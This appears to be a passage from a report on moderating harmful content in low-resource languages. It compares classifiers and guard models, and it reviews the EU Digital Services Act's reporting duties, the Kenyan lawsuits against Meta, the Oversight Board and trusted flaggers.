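Specialised training gave small and inconsistent benefits in the African-language test by Abdullahi and colleagues. It raised the F1 score of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model by about three points, whether the rules were in English or translated. For the 120-billion-parameter model, it raised F1 by one point with English rules and lowered it by 13 with translated ones.

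Most of the models that could use the rules did better when the rules were kept in English, but DynaGuard did better with translated rules, so a company should test both. The study did not run the same models without the rules, so it can't show how much the rules helped.

The rules were only partly local, because GPT-5 wrote them from African experts' questions. A model can follow a bad rule perfectly, so local speakers still need to check that each rule's wording matches what people consider harmful.

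Abdullahi and colleagues also prepared about 15,000 African-language examples for training future models, but they checked translation quality only in the test data. Three-quarters of the Igbo test examples failed that check, so the training data probably contains many bad translations.

### Explanations from minority communities

*Mod-Guide* (Das, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around explanations from people who had encountered insensitive posts. Over a month, the researchers collected 132 examples from eleven Hindu and eleven Chakma participants in Bangladesh, where the Chakma are the largest Indigenous group. Most examples were dismissive or ignorant rather than openly hateful, and each came with reasons why it was hurtful.

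The system stores these examples in a searchable collection. When someone enters a post, the system finds the most similar passages and gives them to GPT-4, which writes feedback in Bengali. The user can choose GPT-4's role, such as teacher, mediator or judge.

One post told people who wanted the army out of the Chittagong Hill Tracts, home to many Indigenous people, that they didn't know how little they knew. Without the retrieved material, GPT-4 found nothing hurtful in the post. With it, GPT-4 called the post dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording, which an Indigenous expert considered more accurate. In another case, GPT-4 missed a sexual insult against Indigenous women both with and without the material.

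In a small evaluation, two experts reviewed answers to ten posts, and 15 users chose which of GPT-4's roles gave the most useful feedback. The test posts came from the same 132 examples the system retrieved from, so it could sometimes retrieve an explanation of the post it was judging. Das and colleagues do not report how the system performed on new posts or how often it objected to harmless ones.

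Mod-Guide is more promising as a tool that advises people before they post than as a system for removing content, because users can ignore bad advice. Automated removal would also require someone to decide whose view prevails when communities disagree, for example about a post criticising idol worship.

### Computing cost, labour and new slang

The table compares what the remedies require. The last column assumes that people have started using a harmless phrase as an insult.

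| Remedy | Computing for each post | Work by speakers of the language | Response to the new insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, then classify | A translator and a classifier | None to start, but someone should check translations | Update the translator, the classifier or both |
| PolyGuard | One model with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Three people checked each of 50 examples per language | Add labelled examples and retrain |
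| CREST | One model with about 0.3 or 0.6 billion parameters | None reported | Add labelled examples and retrain |
| AfriGuard's small classifiers | One 0.27-billion-parameter model per task | 30 annotators and 10 coordinators for ten languages | Add labelled examples and retrain |
| Policy-reading models | One model with 8 to 120 billion parameters in the tests of specialised guards, plus the rules | People who can write and check rules | Add a rule |
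| Mod-Guide | A search and a large language model | 22 participants for the first 132 examples | Add an example and an explanation |

Small classifiers need the least computing power. CREST's developers say it is more than ten times as fast as large guard models, which could matter on a phone or for a platform that checks every post.

Having a model read the rules with each post requires more computation. If a post has 50 tokens and the rules have 300, the model has to process seven times as much text as it would for the post alone. Translating the rules into Amharic could increase their length from 300 tokens to about 2,000 if the tokeniser is unsuited to the language. Processing the rules once and reusing the result reduces the added computation.

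For languages with few speakers online, labour may be the greater constraint. The AfriGuard team needed 40 annotators and coordinators to produce about 20,000 prompts in ten languages. CREST avoids most of this work, but an absurd-sounding translation or a missing insult may then go unnoticed.

Some remedies can be much easier to update than others. When Kenyans began using *sipangwi* as a political insult, a translator might have rendered it literally as "I am not told what to do", and an English classifier would have found nothing to flag. A model that reads a written policy could apply a new rule the same day. But the rule would have to explain the context, or the model might flag everyone quoting the song the phrase came from.

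A word list is even easier to update, including when it is used to search speech. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) describes how researchers searched Wolof and Swahili recordings for words associated with hate speech. They considered this promising for languages with very few resources. Such a search can find recordings for people to review, but it can't distinguish speakers who use an insult from those who condemn it.

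None of these studies measured how quickly accuracy declines as slang changes, or how much of that accuracy an update restores. Researchers could measure both by training a system on posts from one election, running it on posts from the next, and then adding a few examples of the new insults.

### From benchmark to platform

All these results come from benchmarks or small user studies. *Translate, then Detect* has authors at Meta, but it tested publicly available classifiers on public datasets, so it does not show how well Facebook's own systems work. Abdullahi and colleagues warn against treating their results as definitive measures of safety in use.

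A classifier can improve greatly on a benchmark and still be unsuitable for automatic removal. Tiny Aya Earth's F1 rose from 75.5 to 86.8. If its false positive and false negative rates were equal, both fell from 24.5% to 13.2%. On posts of which 0.2% were harmful, its precision would then rise from only 0.6% to 1.3%, so almost 99 of every 100 flagged posts would still be harmless. The model judges chatbot requests, where the share of harmful text may be higher, but a platform would face this problem with any classifier that had similar error rates.

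A platform could test a new classifier without letting it remove anything. It could run the old and new systems on the same Hausa posts for several weeks, then ask Hausa speakers to judge a sample of the posts on which the systems disagreed. This would show which system was right more often, with far less labelling than if the speakers judged every post. The speakers would also need to read some posts that both systems allowed, because otherwise the test would miss insults that neither system detected.

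## What have laws, courts and community organisations changed?

European law requires the largest platforms to publish staff numbers and accuracy figures by language, and a Kenyan court has agreed to hear a case against Meta over posts in Ethiopia. So far, these efforts have done more to produce information than to improve moderation. The European Commission does not appear to have fined any platform for moderating content in a particular language badly, and the Kenyan court has not yet decided whether Meta is liable.

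### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms, with extra duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 42, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, requires these platforms to report every six months how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and what training and linguistic expertise those moderators have. The platforms must also report how accurate their automated tools are in each language. Since July 2025, a common template has included fields for accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct), precision and recall, and for the method used to calculate them.

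The same platforms must assess every year the risks their services create in the EU, and reduce them. The assessment must consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A platform with a weak Arabic classifier should therefore include that weakness in its assessment, even though Arabic is not an official EU language. But the duty is limited to risks in the EU, so it covers Hausa speakers in Italy but not in Nigeria.

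### What the platforms reported

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks the first reports in the common format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows how eight platforms broke down their accuracy figures and what overall results they gave.

| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
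| Facebook | 24 languages | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Snapchat | By country | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | By country | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (users' content) | By country | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | None | 92% | 96% | 93% |

Only Facebook and Instagram covered every official language. The paper contradicts itself on LinkedIn, which it elsewhere describes as reporting by country. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts. A figure for Spain combines Spanish, Catalan and Arabic, so it can't show which speakers suffer most of the errors. X might have defended covering only seven languages under an earlier Council of the European Union text, which required figures only for languages in which a platform used automation,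 but the final law has no such exception.

The accuracy column is close to useless for comparing platforms. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% although its software misses almost half of violations, because harmless posts vastly outnumber harmful ones. Precision and recall also set a minimum for accuracy, if a company calculates all three from the same decisions:

lowest possible accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ precision + 1 ÷ recall − 1)

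Snapchat's minimum is 90%, so the 84% it reported must come from different data or a different definition. TikTok's minimum is 91.7%, almost exactly what it reported. That would make sense if TikTok's test contained very few harmless posts that the software left alone, whereas Facebook's test seems to contain a great many.

The European Commission says the new reporting format makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms make. But platforms also submit their decisions to a public database, and the totals from the two sources can differ widely. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against content that broke its rules, while the database contains 170,000. Facebook's totals differed by only 7%. Some platforms may have fixed such faults in later reports.

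*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that the law doesn't define accuracy. A company can define it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, then improve its score by rejecting more appeals. Re-reviewing a random sample of decisions avoids this, but it costs more and works poorly where there are few decisions to sample.

The law also does not require platforms to set a target in advance, so they have no required target to meet. Agarwal and colleagues propose having companies publish targets for precision and recall, but concede that companies might choose easy ones.

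### Languages outside the rules

About 5 million people in the EU speak Arabic, according to an estimate in *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic* (Haj Taleb, 2026). That is more than four times the number of Facebook users in Latvia, yet platforms must publish figures for Latvian but not Arabic. Haj Taleb proposes that the EU designate additional languages once enough people in the EU use them on a platform, starting with Arabic and perhaps continuing with Turkish, Ukrainian or Urdu. Platforms would publish the same figures for these languages and write explanations of removals in them.

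This would close the largest gap within Europe, but a threshold based on EU users would probably still exclude Hausa, Oromo and Quechua. Irish and Maltese are perhaps the closest the current rules come to covering low-resource languages. For most others, the governments of countries where they are spoken would have to demand the figures.

### Fines and findings

In December 2025, X received the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, for a lack of transparency. European Interest's *Digital Services Act* says X had used a misleading verification badge, obscured information about advertisements and denied researchers access to public data. Of the three, the denial of data matters most for low-resource languages, because outsiders need posts in a language to test how well a platform moderates it. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission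 approved X's compliance plan in July 2026.

The European Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million over its risk assessment. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against online hate, reports that Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. The same reasoning could apply to languages. A platform that used its average error rate across Europe to assess the risk to Maltese speakers would also be relying on information that was too general. This is an inference, since Temu's case was about illegal products.

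Two recent European Commission actions against Meta relate more closely to the quality of moderation. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made Meta's promises to simplify reporting and appeals legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. Three days later, it published *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements. The suggested remedies include adequate training and resources for human reviewers. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The announcement doesn't mention differences between languages.

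### The lawsuits in Kenya

In November 2021, a group of men in Ethiopia followed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, home from his university and shot him dead. Three weeks earlier, a Facebook post had begun a series of attacks on him, and a viral post linked him to the party then at war with the government. His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. He was joined by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International adviser whom posts had falsely accused of being the party's agent. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful content during the war.

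Meta argued that it is not registered in Kenya and that its terms of service send disputes to American courts. The High Court refused to strike out the case because Facebook's content was being reviewed at a centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed the case. The court has not ruled on their main claims. In the opinion article *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) explains that a hearing on November 12, 2026 was to deal with Meta's objections to new evidence.

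The court's reasoning might encourage companies to avoid local reviewers. If a platform judged Amharic posts only with software run from abroad, a Kenyan court would have one less ground for hearing a case. A victory for the petitioners might also do little to improve content review, since their complaint is largely about how Facebook ranks posts.

The moderators' cases concern working conditions and dismissals. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that moderators laid off by Sama could sue Meta in Kenya, although they worked for a contractor. In another suit, 30 former moderators are demanding 120 million Kenyan shillings each, or 3.6 billion in total, from Meta and Sama's Kenyan company, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the dispute over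 who is responsible for moderators' mental health was still open last month.

These suits could improve moderation indirectly, because reviewers who get proper breaks and medical care might stay longer and make fewer mistakes. But higher costs could push companies to replace reviewers with software, as Meta is already doing.

### Recommendations from the Oversight Board

Meta can decline the Oversight Board's recommendations. In 2021, after a case about a Punjabi video, the Board asked Meta to translate its public rules into Punjabi, and Meta did. Later that year, the Board found that Facebook had wrongly removed a Burmese post after misreading criticism of China as an attack on Chinese people. The Board recommended that Meta give reviewers their internal instructions in the language they review. Meta declined, arguing that instructions in English kept enforcement consistent.

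Meta accepted the recommendation that helps users understand the rules and rejected the one that would have changed how reviewers work, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

The Oversight Board is now studying the use of language models in content moderation. It has early, confidential access to Meta's new system, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). In October it asked the public for research on low-resource languages and for ways to audit such systems. It has not yet published findings.

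In March, the Board welcomed the system's potential to improve moderation in low-resource languages, but also called for independent oversight and more data. The Board's access lets it judge better than outside researchers whether moderation has improved. However, confidentiality may prevent it from publishing error rates for individual languages.

### Local organisations that report posts

Platforms must prioritise reports from trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations that EU countries' regulators approve. Few actions follow these reports. In the second half of 2025, Facebook recorded 1,116 actions following trusted flaggers' reports, 155,213 following other reports of illegal content, and 172 million on its own initiative for breaches of its rules. TikTok recorded 120 following trusted flaggers' reports. Trusted flaggers can help with a few dangerous posts, but they can't make up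 for a classifier that makes mistakes every day.

The work also costs the organisations money. One study of trusted flaggers is titled *There is literally zero funding* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues cite research suggesting that limited resources make it harder for flaggers to report effectively without contributing to excessive removals.

Meta's own trusted partner programme also operates outside Europe. Gathimba writes that Ethiopian partners complained that the company responded complacently to their reports, and that Facebook staff told one partner they were not "arbiters of truth". Internews, a charity that supports local media, reported in 2023 that partners in Ukraine could expect an answer within 72 hours, while reports about the war in Tigray could go unanswered for months, longer than the three weeks between the first post about Meareg Amare and his killing.

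### Who controls the data

Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, builds datasets with native speakers and releases many of the datasets for download. MasakhaNER, for example, labels names of people, places and organisations in news texts in ten African languages. Such datasets help train models to process these languages at all, although MasakhaNER has no labels for hate speech. Community-trained classifiers have done well on some tests, though nobody has shown that these datasets improved moderation on a platform.

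Publishing a dataset openly saves a small Kenyan developer the cost of labelling, but the speakers who made it lose most of their control over who uses it and for what. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, kept control of its speech recordings, and its licence requires that any use benefit Māori. A community that does this can refuse a company it distrusts, but that company's classifiers may then remain worse in the community's language.

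Neither approach gives communities access to the data that platforms hold. The EU's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers access to public posts, but only to study risks in the EU, so it gives no such right to someone investigating Hausa posts in Nigeria.

### Could stronger duties silence people?

A platform that faces fines for leaving harmful posts up can protect itself by removing more posts. This would do the most damage in languages where its detection tools are least accurate. Suppose 200 of every 100,000 posts in each language are harmful, and the platform lowers its cut-off for removal to catch 40 more of them. If this raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5% in English and from 1% to 10% in Hausa, the platform wrongly removes about 400 more posts per 100,000 in English and about 9,000 more in Hausa.

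Arabic speakers have reason to worry about platforms removing legitimate content. Haj Taleb recounts that Human Rights Watch documented over 1,000 cases in which Meta unjustifiably removed or otherwise suppressed peaceful content about Palestine. Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of war crimes, found that Google had removed 123,229 of the 1,177,394 Syrian videos the group had backed up, including records of chemical attacks. But those backups date from 2012 to 2018, before the DSA existed, so they show how much platforms can remove without such a law, not the law's effect.

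The EU replies that the DSA treats excessive removal as a risk in its own right and doesn't rule on individual posts. It makes this argument in a report that Tech Policy Press describes as a tactical rebuttal to critics. Haj Taleb acknowledges the danger of excessive removal and would require better explanations and appeals in Arabic alongside any new duty. Appeals correct many mistakes. Users contested about 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30%, according to Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. But appeals help only people who know how to file them, and an appeal in Hausa needs a reviewer who can read it.

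The reply is most convincing for laws that require platforms to publish both precision and recall. A platform that simply removed more posts would usually raise its recall but lower its precision, so readers could see that a larger share of its removals were mistakes. If platforms publish neither figure for a language, outsiders can't tell whether a stricter rule is protecting people or silencing them. Regulators should probably require both figures before penalising platforms for the posts they miss.
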